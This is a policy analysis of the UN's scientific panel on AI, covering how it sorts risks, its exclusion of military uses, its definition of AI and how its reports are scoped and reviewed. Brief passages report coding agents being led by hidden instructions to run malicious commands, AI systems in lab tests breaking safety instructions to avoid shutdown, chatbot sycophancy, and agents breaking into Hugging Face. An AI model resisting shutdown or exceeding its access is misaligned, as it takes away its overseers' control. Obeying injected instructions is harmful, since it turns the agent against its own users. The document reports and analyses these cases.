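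Mixing the two kinds of system creates a separate problem, because many of the Panel's best-documented benefits come from task-specific AI, while the harms it describes at greatest length come mainly from general-purpose systems. The benefits include the screening of more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and AlphaFold's predictions of the structures of more than 200 million proteins. The harms include flattery of vulnerable users, deception and loss of control. Salvaggio (2026) noticed the same split in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

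The comprehensive report could state, for each benefit and harm, which kind of AI system the evidence concerns. Otherwise, a minister who reads that AI has enormous benefits and considerable risks could conclude that a country must accept risky chatbots to get better eye screening, when it can have the screening without the chatbots. The Panel says that task-specific systems are easier to govern in high-stakes fields and that diagnostic tools fit within existing medical regulation.

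### The seven domains

The Panel sorts its findings into seven domains. Three are mainly about societal risks, one about economic risks and one about security risks. The other two, on the science of AI and its governance, are relevant to all three types of risk. The table also matches each domain with the closest of four working groups. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested these groups while the resolution was still under negotiation. Morse and Trager work with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI).

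| The Panel's domain | Main kind of risk | Closest proposed working group |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | All three | Capabilities and risks |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | Societal | Sustainable development goals |
| Economic implications | Economic | Impacts |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Security, with a societal part on the environment | Capabilities and risks; Impacts |
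| Human rights, information and democracy | Societal, with some security | Impacts |
| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Societal | Impacts |
| Management, governance and reliability | All three | None, except for testing |

The societal domains cover the widest range of people. Those affected include an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries whose images have been turned into sexualised deepfakes, and patients who depend on machine translation. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel also reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, although the evidence on whether this is safe lags well behind.

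On the economy, the Panel mostly describes uncertainty. Conservative forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1% over ten years, but in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The members treat the distribution of any gains as the central open question. They want national statistical offices to get better data from AI developers so that countries can measure effects on wages and jobs themselves.

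The security domain covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI, and systems that act against their users' intentions. It also includes energy use, water use and electronic waste, which have little in common with the other topics. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents or code and got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The Panel also describes how Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found old flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being exceptionally secure. Fixes to the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Attackers can use the same ability to find flaws before defenders fix them.

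Some risks fit more than one category, however they are sorted. The Panel places election deepfakes under human rights and democracy, including phone calls that used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to tell voters not to take part in a primary. A security service would regard the same calls as an attack. Similarly, a competition authority would treat the concentration of advanced chips in a few firms as an economic matter, while a government that fears losing its supply would treat it as a security matter.

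Morse and colleagues organised their groups around what governments want to know. Each would have 15 to 20 experts:

- The group on capabilities and risks would assess advanced systems, including malicious use, malfunction and loss of control. It would also try to agree on a definition of risk and on possible thresholds for judging it.
- The group on impacts would follow changes in the economy and society, such as those in labour markets, climate and privacy.
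- The group on accessibility would collect what governments and workers need to know in order to use AI.
- The group on the sustainable development goals, the UN's targets for 2030, would study practical uses such as vaccine development and irrigation.

Two of these four groups deal mainly with access and benefits, a larger share than in the Panel's scheme. The preliminary report has no separate domain for accessibility, which it discusses in various parts of an earlier chapter on the general evidence. The Panel gives much more room to human rights and children, which the Oxford plan would have included in its already crowded impacts group. The Panel also asks whether the instruments for governing AI work, a question that none of the four groups would clearly have covered.

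The idea most worth adopting from Morse and colleagues is an agreed definition of risk. The preliminary report has none, so a reader cannot tell whether the Panel considers software attacks a greater risk than chatbots that encourage suicidal users. Any ranking would involve values as well as science, but a common definition would at least require authors in every domain to report the same things, such as how likely and how severe a harm is and how many people it would reach.

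The General Assembly let the Panel establish working groups "as needed". The IPCC has had permanent working groups, while IPBES, according to Pouget and colleagues, forms and dissolves its groups in response to demand. Flexibility suits a technology that changes so quickly, and the Panel already plans briefs on subjects as different as child safety, financial markets and space. But a subject without a permanent group can drop out of the next report without anyone deciding to drop it.

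Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN concentrate on issues that most need international coordination and avoid ones that other international bodies already handle. Attacks on shared software and the release of open-weight models clearly pass that test. Teacher training looks like a matter for each country, but it may also be the subject on which a small country has most to learn from others' mistakes, and that country may have no other assessment to consult. The test is therefore better for deciding how much space a subject gets than for excluding it.

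### What the military exclusion removes

The exclusion of military uses became stricter over six weeks in mid-2025. In the second revision of the United Nations draft resolution, it appeared only in a statement that the Global Digital Compact's commitments lay "in the non-military domain". The third revision, dated 24 June, applied it to the resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and governments kept that wording in the final text.

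Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned in June that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, even where they clearly affect human rights. This has happened only in part, because the resolution excludes military purposes rather than a type of technology. The Panel can still examine a language model that an army also uses, but not the army's use of it.

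That line is awkward for chemical and biological weapons. The Panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that researchers have a poor understanding of how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. It lists this as an evidence gap, but only for "non-State actors". It also says its mandate excludes chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military domain. If a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, the Panel can therefore assess the danger from an extremist group with a rented laboratory, but not from a state weapons programme with hundreds of trained staff.

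This reading of the mandate is arguably stricter than necessary. The resolution refers to "artificial intelligence for military purposes", and a commercial chatbot does not obviously fit that description just because a weapons scientist consults it. The Panel may have preferred a cautious interpretation in its first year, when a dispute over its powers could have done it a lot of harm.

A security assessment can still be useful within the limit. European regulators already have a civilian list of security risks. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a voluntary EU code that directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Researchers can test for all four without investigating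 any country's armed forces, because a model's ability to find a software flaw or explain a laboratory technique does not depend on who is using it.

The gap matters more when the Panel assesses what is likely to happen than when it assesses what a model can do. States have the money, laboratories and staff to use a dangerous capability that an amateur could not. Rivalry between armed forces also affects how fast civilian systems develop. The Panel warns of a "race to the bottom" caused by competition between corporations and countries, but it cannot study the military part of that competition. Its estimates of security risk are therefore best read as a minimum.

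No other part of the UN is filling the gap with an assessment. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation between the UN's work on military and civilian AI. On the military side, Guterres published a report in June 2025 that summarised 49 submissions, 31 of them from governments. The dangers that states named included less time for targeting decisions, loss of human control and unintended escalation. The report's summary of views is useful to diplomats, but it does not establish which of these dangers the evidence supports. The General Assembly then scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

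Excluding military AI probably made the Panel easier to create. The General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution, 79/325, without a vote, whereas its December 2025 resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to five, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. A mandate that covered weapons would have risked the same opposition. The United States still rejected the Global Dialogue within a month of resolution 79/325's adoption, so the exclusion did not secure lasting American support.

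Military and civilian AI may also become harder to separate. Bruun and colleagues note that the European Commission departed from the EU's habit of governing the two separately when it made defence one of 11 priority sectors in its October 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI. As more governments plan for both together, the Panel will find fewer purely civilian systems.

### Whether the Panel's definition hides AI's makers

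The resolution does not define AI, so the Panel had to write its own definition. It describes AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and says that today's systems all "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, argues that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems and decide what they are for.

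The OECD's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 brought back the word "designed", but the Panel's definition leaves it out, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio expects the omission to spread, because governments without their own AI researchers may start from the Panel's wording and then find it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

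Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere" and finds it throughout the preliminary report. For example, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training models on people's ratings of their answers, and executives then released the product. Another example is that the Panel barely mentions the workers who label data and moderate content, and does so mainly when it calls human-labelled data a "bottleneck".

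The text supports some of this. The definition omits people, and the sentence on sycophancy attributes a commercial outcome to the chatbot. The text lists data annotation among the stages of the AI supply chain that need more study, but does not mention annotators' working conditions there. The Panel names Anthropic when it describes Mythos finding software flaws, but does not name the company behind the chatbot in its account of a 14-year-old boy's suicide. UN News's report on the launch quoted Bengio as warning that science cannot yet rule out a catastrophe caused by AI alone or by people misusing it, a warning that does not include developers among the causes.

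But Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that the people responsible are effectively absent from the United Nations' preliminary report. The report says that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and traces it to choices in training, instructions and system design. Even the passage on sycophancy goes on to blame systems "rewarded for validation rather than accuracy or care", and the Panel asks for legal incentives for companies to build safer products. Salvaggio quotes the Panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm but treats it as an exception, when it is closer to a theme that the Panel applies inconsistently.

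Salvaggio also suspects that the definition reflects Bengio's concern with AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect, though the article offers no evidence about who drafted the definition. Assessors do need a way to describe such behaviour. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and it would be misleading to imply that a developer chose this. But the developer still trained the system and decided whether to release it.

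The Panel could fix most of this by adding a sentence to its definition saying that people and organisations set a system's objectives, choose its data and decide how to deploy it. This would not breach the rule against prescribing policy. Salvaggio's comparison with the IPCC is strong here, because the IPCC states plainly that human activity causes global warming but leaves governments to decide how to respond.

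### One report or two

Before the UN settled any of this, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single report could be broad, fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once. Covering many subjects attracts more governments, but it slows the work and gives them more to argue about. Rigour normally means relying on peer-reviewed studies, but much of the newest evidence on advanced AI appears outside peer review or stays inside companies. Involving governments wins their acceptance, but it takes time and can weaken the findings, especially on uncertain subjects such as the likelihood of future disasters.

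One proposal is to divide the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists at another institution would write a narrower report, at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions for the second report but would have little say over the answers, so its authors would be freer to consider forecasts and scenarios.

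The two organisations would also have to stay in contact without depending on each other. Pouget and colleagues suggested a written agreement under which the UN would formally request the annual report as an input, with joint events and shared advisers. They warned against linking the publication dates, since a delay at the UN would hold up the scientists. They also warned the UN against using the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, because governments that had no part in it might reject the result.

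Two reports did come out in 2026. The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, appeared in February, and the Panel, with Bengio as one of its two co-chairs, published its own in July. On paper, the division of subjects resembles the proposal, since the International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and the Panel's mandate covers everything outside the military.

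The Panel made general-purpose AI its main topic too, and it works to an annual timetable without government approval of its text. Both reports are therefore quick reviews by scientists. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to produce a slower report, in which governments would work through the evidence with the authors, but no such report exists.

The overlap also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. The same scientist helped to lead both, and the Panel cites the 2026 safety report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma, the dependence of safety testing on developers' goodwill and the judgement that current governance instruments are insufficient. This is a mild form of the dependence that Pouget and colleagues warned about, since the Panel has 39 other members, including its other co-chair, the journalist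 Maria Ressa, and cites more than 380 works.

Shared leadership also has an advantage, because Bengio knows what the safety report has covered and can keep the Panel from repeating it, although coordination that depends on him will end when he leaves. Pouget and colleagues expected scientists who contributed to both reports to help align them. They also cited the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change that influenced the UN's work because of its quality.

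The Panel could leave most of the detail on advanced systems to the safety report and spend more of its effort on subjects that report does not cover, such as task-specific AI, benefits and effects on development. It should not drop advanced AI altogether, because many governments have had no say in any other assessment of it. It can add evidence from places that developers neglect in their tests. The Panel already reports two problems that a safety test conducted only in English would miss: AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, such as scams in East Africa that work through mobile money.

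## Scoping each assessment: justification, questions and limits

The Panel's mandate to assess "opportunities, risks and impacts" covers almost everything except military uses, so someone still has to choose the subject of each report. This step, called scoping, means deciding before writing starts which questions an assessment will answer and within what limits. Governments approve the scope of IPCC reports, but the Panel's 40 members choose their own subjects. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says only that they may write briefs on topics "of their choosing".

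### How the IPCC and IPBES choose subjects

The IPCC decides separately whether to write a report and what to put in it. According to *IPCC approves outlines of the first two reports*, from Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water, governments chose cities as the subject of a special report during the previous assessment cycle but did not approve the outline until 2024.

Experts draft the outline at a scoping meeting. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the relevant Bureau members select the participants. The plenary of governments can change the draft before approving it, and also sets the budget and schedule. For the cities report, the IPCC (2024) approved chapter headings with topics listed under them, and a timetable ending in March 2027, when governments are due to approve the summary. The outline sets the topics the authors must discuss but leaves the conclusions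 to them.

An assessment's subject can also come from a treaty. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on global warming of 1.5°C, and IISD (2016) reported the following October that the IPCC had adopted an outline. The title alone settled several questions of scope by specifying the amount of warming, the baseline (pre-industrial temperatures) and the emissions pathways to consider.

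Every special report draws on the same volunteer scientists as the main assessment, so the IPCC adopted criteria in 2003 for deciding which ones to write, and amended them in 2008. The proposal behind the criteria, the IPCC's *Framework and Set of Criteria for Establishing Priorities for Special Reports* (2002), is a series of yes-or-no questions, two of which can stop a report, at least temporarily. The IPCC would probably defer a subject if the literature could not support an authoritative assessment that differed from existing ones. It would also defer a report that needed so many experts that it endangered the main assessment.

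The other questions mostly affect a proposal's priority. A report ranks higher if it is for the UN climate convention or could inform a specific international policy question. It ranks lower if the same scientists are already writing one for another organisation, although the IPCC might then consider a joint report. Finally, the IPCC asks whether a theme within the main assessment would cover the topic equally well. If published IPCC reports already contain the material, the IPCC can repackage it as a shorter technical paper.

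IPBES relies more on formal requests. Under a procedure its plenary adopted in 2013, governments and biodiversity treaties submit requests, and UN bodies and other organisations can send suggestions. Submitters explain how urgent the matter is, which policy or process the work would serve, what earlier studies have not covered, how much literature and expertise exist, and what the work would cost. The Bureau and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel rank the submissions, and the plenary makes the final choice. A small country can therefore propose a subject in writing and find out how it ranked.

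The UN's AI panel has no such procedure. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but does not explain how a government would propose one or how its members would choose between competing requests.

### Four tests for a proposed AI assessment

The IPCC and IPBES criteria suggest four tests for a proposed AI assessment. Three adapt questions already in those criteria, while the requirement that effects cross borders is largely new. Requiring a proposal to pass all four would also be new, since the two bodies use most of their criteria to rank proposals. No UN body has adopted these tests as a set.

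| Test | Where it comes from | What a proposer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A pending decision | IPCC question on policy relevance; IPBES questions on urgency and policy use | Who will decide what, and by when |
| Enough new evidence | IPCC question on the literature; IPBES question on literature and expertise | Studies that could change what a reader of the last review would conclude |
| Effects across borders | Synthesis, with a partial precedent in IPBES's question on geographic scope | Harm or benefit that spreads between countries, or a choice that many countries face |
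| No adequate existing review | IPCC question on earlier reports; IPBES question on remaining gaps | What other reviews cover and what they leave out |

The test on new evidence is the hardest to apply to AI. The IPCC can defer a subject until the literature matures, but a government deciding this year whether to allow AI companions for children cannot wait. If the Panel applied the test strictly, it would drop some subjects on which governments most need help. A brief showing that confident claims rest on two small studies can help a minister, even if it leaves the main question unanswered. The Panel should therefore require only enough evidence to correct a common belief, which is less than the IPCC requires.

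The IPCC has little need to test whether a subject crosses borders, because greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever they come from. For AI, a strict cross-border test would exclude teacher training and most of health care. That would be a mistake, because many governments face the same choices about AI in schools and few can afford to study them alone. The looser test in the table would admit those subjects but exclude a dispute over one country's procurement rules.

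The United Nations says that the Panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses". That may justify having the Panel, but not every subject it might choose. To avoid duplication, a brief on the risks of advanced models would have to add something to the International AI Safety Report, and one on jobs to the work of the International Labour Organization (ILO).

A proposal could pass all four tests and still have to wait for experts or money. The IPCC's questions about both matter more for a panel of 40 people, who write the annual report as well as the briefs.

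### Fixing the limits

Once a subject has passed, the people scoping it need to set at least six limits:

- The class of AI system, such as general-purpose chatbots or diagnostic tools. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, so the scope should say whether authors may rely on tests of a model alone.
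- The population and region. ILO and World Bank research on Latin America found exposure to generative AI concentrated among urban, educated workers in formal jobs, so findings about them may say little about street traders.
- The type of harm or benefit. "Effects on work" could mean employment, pay, hours or the quality of jobs, and these can move in different directions.
- The time horizon, with measured effects kept apart from projections.
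- The scenarios and the baseline, meaning the possible futures that authors will consider and the situation with which they will compare them.
- The depth, from a few pages on one question to a full review of a field.

A poorly defined baseline can change what a number means. In its section on the economy, the Panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and gives the median estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity growth as about 1.2% a year by 2030. A footnote describes the same figure simply as productivity growth. If the footnote is right, the figure includes growth that would have happened without AI, and a finance ministry that attributed all of it to AI would greatly overestimate AI's effect. A scope that required authors to state AI's effect relative to a future without further AI progress would have exposed the discrepancy.

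In the same survey, most of the disagreement among experts was within each scenario for AI progress, and much less was between scenarios. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would respond to a given level of AI, so scenarios that vary only the speed of technical progress would miss most of the uncertainty. For employment, it would be more useful to vary how quickly employers adopt AI and whether they use it to replace beginners or to train them.

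### Who collects the data and who analyses it

The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes four ways UN bodies assess risk. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University wrote it shortly after the General Assembly created the Panel in 2025.

| Approach | Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Scope | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
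| 1. Global assessment by the UN | UN | UN | Global | IPCC; the UN disaster risk office's global framework |
| 2. National assessment by the UN | UN | UN | National | Classification of food insecurity and famine risk |
| 3. National assessment reported to the UN | National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | National and global | Epidemic risks (WHO); nuclear self-assessments (IAEA) |
| 4. National assessment using UN data | UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank climate data portal |

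The first approach works well for finding trends that cross borders, but it can miss local conditions. The second lets assessors compare countries and helps countries with few analysts, but it is expensive and requires the UN to coordinate with many national agencies. The third gives most of the work to people who know the country, but their reports vary in quality and some arrive late or incomplete. The fourth leaves the evaluation to each country, so it helps least where governments lack analysts.

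The Global Observatory article places the IPCC under the first approach, although the IPCC's authors collect no data themselves. The Panel cannot collect data either, because its mandate limits it to existing research. In practice, the first approach means reviewing published work, which is what the Panel's members did in their preliminary report, as Fournier-Tombs had expected. The second approach would need a separate organisation to gather the data, and the article suggests that observatories run by the OECD or UNESCO could expand to do this.

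Fournier-Tombs also wants the Panel to use repeatable methods, so that governments can compare risk from year to year and see whether their policies are working. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,600 risks, far too many for the Panel's 40 members to measure every year. Scoping therefore has to include choosing a few indicators and keeping them long enough to show a trend.

The article is less convincing when it says that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. A country whose graduates work for foreign call centres could lose those jobs when companies abroad adopt AI, even if few local firms use it. A scope based only on domestic adoption would miss that loss.

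### A scoping paper on AI and early-career employment

Employment is a useful subject for a trial because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists labour-market effects among its evidence gaps and mentions early-career workers as potentially exposed. The Panel gives an age range (22 to 25) for the American study it cites and none for the Danish one, so a reader cannot tell how far their different results really conflict. A one-page scoping paper for a thematic brief might look like this:

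| Item | Proposed scope |
|---|---|
| Main question | Has general-purpose AI changed the chances of people starting work in the occupations where employers use it most? |
| Pending decision | Whether governments use the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact to seek better data on AI and jobs; national decisions on training and apprenticeships |
| Other reasons | New studies conflict; employers can move entry-level work between countries; the existing reviews that the Panel cites estimate which jobs AI could affect more than what happened to young workers |
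| AI systems | General-purpose models and agents that employers use for office work, customer service and programming |
| People and places | Workers in their first five years of employment, with separate results for ages 22 to 25; at least one country from each UN region if data allow |
| Period and baseline | Measured effects since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, against earlier trends and older workers in the same occupations |
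| Scenarios | To 2030, with slow or fast adoption, and with employers either replacing beginners or training them to use AI |
| Further questions | Do employers dismiss beginners or stop hiring them? Which new entry-level jobs does AI create? Do apprenticeships or employment protection change the result? |
| Indicators | Employment, new hires, starting pay, hours and training, by age and occupation; measured use of AI by employers |
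| Exclusions | Military jobs, industrial robots, school education, economy-wide productivity, and recommendations on taxes or hiring subsidies |
| Depth | A brief of about 20 pages, reviewing published studies and official statistics |

The pending decision is the weakest part of this case, because the General Assembly is unlikely to decide anything about apprenticeships when it reviews the Compact. But the Panel wants countries to get better data from AI developers, and the review would be a reasonable occasion to discuss that. The national decisions matter more to young workers but have no common deadline.

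The scope also had to define who counted as a beginner. Ages 22 to 25 suit countries where many people start work after university, but would miss most beginners in places where people start at 16. Counting everyone in their first five years of work would include them, although researchers may not have the data to do this everywhere. Also reporting results for ages 22 to 25 would let readers compare them with the American study.

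Leaving out new jobs would bias the brief towards bad news, because authors would count losses in existing occupations but not work that appeared elsewhere. The Panel notes that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. It also warns of companies that exaggerate their claims about AI, particularly when they blame it for layoffs. The indicators therefore include hiring records and measured use of AI, but not the reasons companies give for dismissing people.

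The third approach in the Global Observatory's article would suit this brief best. Statistical offices could analyse their own payroll or survey data using a common template and publish the results, which the Panel could review as existing research. But the Panel cannot require them to take part, and the countries with the least information on young workers would probably be least able to contribute. The authors would have to say which regions were missing and avoid presenting an average of the rest as a global result.

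Before starting, the members should ask the ILO whether it has a similar review under way. If it does, a joint report, which the IPCC model allows, would make better use of both organisations' experts than two competing briefs.

### How the Panel has chosen its subjects

The Panel gave no comparable justification for the subjects in its preliminary report. It says the report covers only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but does not explain how the members chose them. That is understandable, since a new body produced the report in three months, but readers cannot tell whether the members left a subject out because they thought it minor, lacked good evidence or had no time to write about it.

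In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named three specific subjects for later briefs: AI and the environment, AI and child safety, and the effectiveness of instruments for governing AI. It also listed broader possibilities covering AI in space, quantum technology, legal and judicial systems, and financial markets. Employment is not among them, although the Panel said the list was incomplete.

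The Panel's evidence gaps also include governance instruments and the environment, where it says standard measurements are lacking. Both briefs might have to wait under the IPCC's criteria, but they could go ahead under the looser evidence test if the scoping papers limited them to describing what is known, without judging which instruments work best.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted the Panel's first brief, whose subject was not on the July list. A panel that could write only about subjects chosen months earlier would have had to ignore the break-in.

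Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* why the Panel chose to examine this incident first, and why it treated the incident as a problem of agentic AI. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve agents. In their view, the choice of case and the emphasis on "loss of control" steered the Panel towards technical remedies and away from the question of who should be liable.

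The incident was a defensible choice of topic. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, drew on new evidence from disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The Panel also argued that such failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single country or organisation sees enough of them to identify every pattern. That is a good reason for an international body to study them. METR had already investigated the incident, but the Panel set it against wider research. Publishing the brief during the General Assembly brought attention, but the case for the topic is weakest on whether a decision was pending, because the Panel's summary mentions no decision that the findings were meant to inform.

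The objection to the framing is only partly fair. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and Tucker and colleagues themselves quote a passage in which the Panel attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices. The brief also discusses civil liability, though the critics think it gives the subject too little weight. They are right that the emphasis matters, because readers looking for ways to prevent a repeat will mostly consider the causes the brief examines.

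The Panel could have dealt with this before publication by issuing a one-page scoping paper and inviting comments for a few days. In it, the Panel could have said whether it would assess the companies' security practices and legal liability as fully as the agents' behaviour. Critics might still have disliked the answer, but they could have objected while there was time to change the questions.

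## Stages of producing a report and how long they take

Once an assessment has its questions, the authors have to draft the text, send it out for review and respond to the reviewers' comments. These stages took the IPCC three and a half years for the first working group's report in its sixth cycle. The Panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, apparently with no formal outside review. Its first comprehensive report has to be ready for a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the previous meeting. That is enough time for one thorough outside review, but only if the members plan for it from the start.

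### One IPCC report from start to finish

Working Group I published its report on the physical science of climate change in August 2021. Experts had drafted the outline in Addis Ababa in May 2017, and governments approved it that September. According to the IPCC's *Authors* page, governments and observer organisations then had six weeks to nominate authors, and the Bureaus of the three working groups chose the teams at a two-day meeting in January 2018.

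Ho and colleagues described these 234 scientists as coming from 66 countries and drawing on 14,000 papers, although the IPCC counts 64 countries. The 31 Coordinating Lead Authors and 167 Lead Authors wrote the chapters, and 36 Review Editors oversaw the handling of comments.

The authors needed 15 months to produce a draft that outsiders could read. The IPCC's (2018) calendar for Working Group II gives an idea of how that time is spent. It allowed three months from the authors' first meeting to an internal draft, and six weeks for an internal review. After a second meeting, the authors had another 11 weeks to finish the first formal draft, and staff had two weeks to compile it.

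The table shows the later stages of Working Group I's report, with dates from the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working group I contribution* and *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021). The last column is an inference from who works on the text at each stage.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Errors that people at this stage are best placed to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first draft | January 2018 – April 2019 | 15 months | Gaps and overlaps between chapters |
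| Expert review | 29 April – 23 June 2019 | 8 weeks | Missing or misread studies |
| Revision | June 2019 – March 2020 | 8 months | Contradictions that the comments exposed |
| Expert and government review | 2 March – 5 June 2020 | Nearly 14 weeks (8 planned) | Errors about particular countries; mistakes that crept in during revision |
| Further revision and final government review | June 2020 – July 2021 | Nearly 14 months | Outdated findings; summary statements that go beyond the chapters |
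| Approval session | 26 July – 6 August 2021 | 12 days | Ambiguous wording in the summary |
| Copy-editing and layout | August 2021 – April 2022 | Nearly 9 months | Wrong references, faulty figures and small slips |

The pandemic accounts for some of this. It extended the second review by almost six weeks and moved the authors' later meetings and the approval session online. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) described the online session as unprecedented in scale and ambition.

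Even with the extension, reviewers had the first two drafts for only 150 days, about 12% of the time between the choice of authors and the end of the approval session. Authors spent most of the remaining time writing and revising, so shorter comment periods would have saved little. To produce a report every year, authors have to save time mainly on reading the literature, drafting and answering comments.

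Answering review comments is a big job. The IPCC counted 1,891 individual expert reviewers and 47 of its 195 member governments. They sent 23,462 comments on the first draft and 51,387 on the second, and governments sent another 3,158 on the final draft. That is nearly 400 comments for each of the 198 chapter authors. The second draft also drew more comments than the first in the other two working groups, partly because governments join the review at that stage. Many reviewers evidently still had objections to the second draft, though the higher count doesn't prove that it had more errors.

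Some of the work of handling review comments was avoidable. In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), authors complained that the tools were outdated. They had to merge spreadsheets after working in parallel, and sometimes answered the same comment twice. Many asked for a shared online system, which the Panel could set up before inviting reviewers.

According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2022), staff and authors kept correcting references, figures and wording after approval, until the end of April 2022. They had hoped to finish by February, but the same staff were busy with the other working groups' approval sessions. The final version ran to 2,392 pages. Translation took longer because volunteer scientists had to correct the translators' drafts. When Working Group I wrote its account for the IPCC's September 2022 session, only the translations of the glossary and the summary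 for policymakers were complete.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's best-known mistake passed two rounds of review. In 2007 Working Group II wrote in its chapter on Asia that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Many of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which repeated one glaciologist's speculation.

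Reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but the date stayed in the published report. Governments had no chance to catch the error at the approval session because the claim was not in the summary they approved line by line. Working Group I had glacier specialists, but the sentence was in another group's report. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

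The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council recommended enforcing the existing review process more strongly, with Review Editors using their full authority to make authors deal with comments and reflect genuine controversies in the text.

The council also proposed that Review Editors summarise the most significant issues soon after the comments arrived, so that important objections would not get lost among tens of thousands of minor ones. Authors would answer those issues in detail and other substantive comments briefly, but would not reply to purely editorial ones. The council criticised the IPCC's slow response to the glacier error and recommended an executive committee that could act between plenary sessions. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a protocol for handling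 alleged errors.

One person with the authority to demand a source would probably have caught the glacier claim, which a third round of review might also have missed. Tracing the reference back to a magazine article would have taken an afternoon, so a body with less time than the IPCC could also make this kind of check.

### How the Panel wrote its preliminary report

In Working Group II's calendar, the authors reached an internal draft three months after their first meeting. The Panel's members had about the same time to write a whole report. In the United Nations report, they list more than 60 virtual meetings, or more than four a week, and one three-day plenary in person. The plenary was presumably the one in Madrid, which opened on 22 April, according to La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report came out ten weeks later.

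Three people from UN University helped the members draft and edit the text, and answered to the Panel on its substance. There were also nine rapporteurs from UN departments and agencies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The members list the rapporteurs without explaining their role, which may have been only to take notes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments had wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support.

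The members do not describe any outside review. Their account covers only their own meetings, treats "wider consultation with external experts" as a later step, and names staff and donors but no reviewers. Specialists may well have read parts of the draft, however, because the members' mandate lets them consult outside experts informally.

The 40 members did at least check one another's work. A health researcher on the Panel, for example, could question what a computer scientist had written about diagnosis. The members say the text represents a "broad consensus", although no member has to endorse every point. But they all had the same deadline and a stake in finishing, so they were badly placed to ask whether the report was ready.

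Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said in the UN press release that the realities the Panel describes were now "independently verified". The members are independent authors because neither governments nor the UN control them, but verification would require someone who had not written the text.

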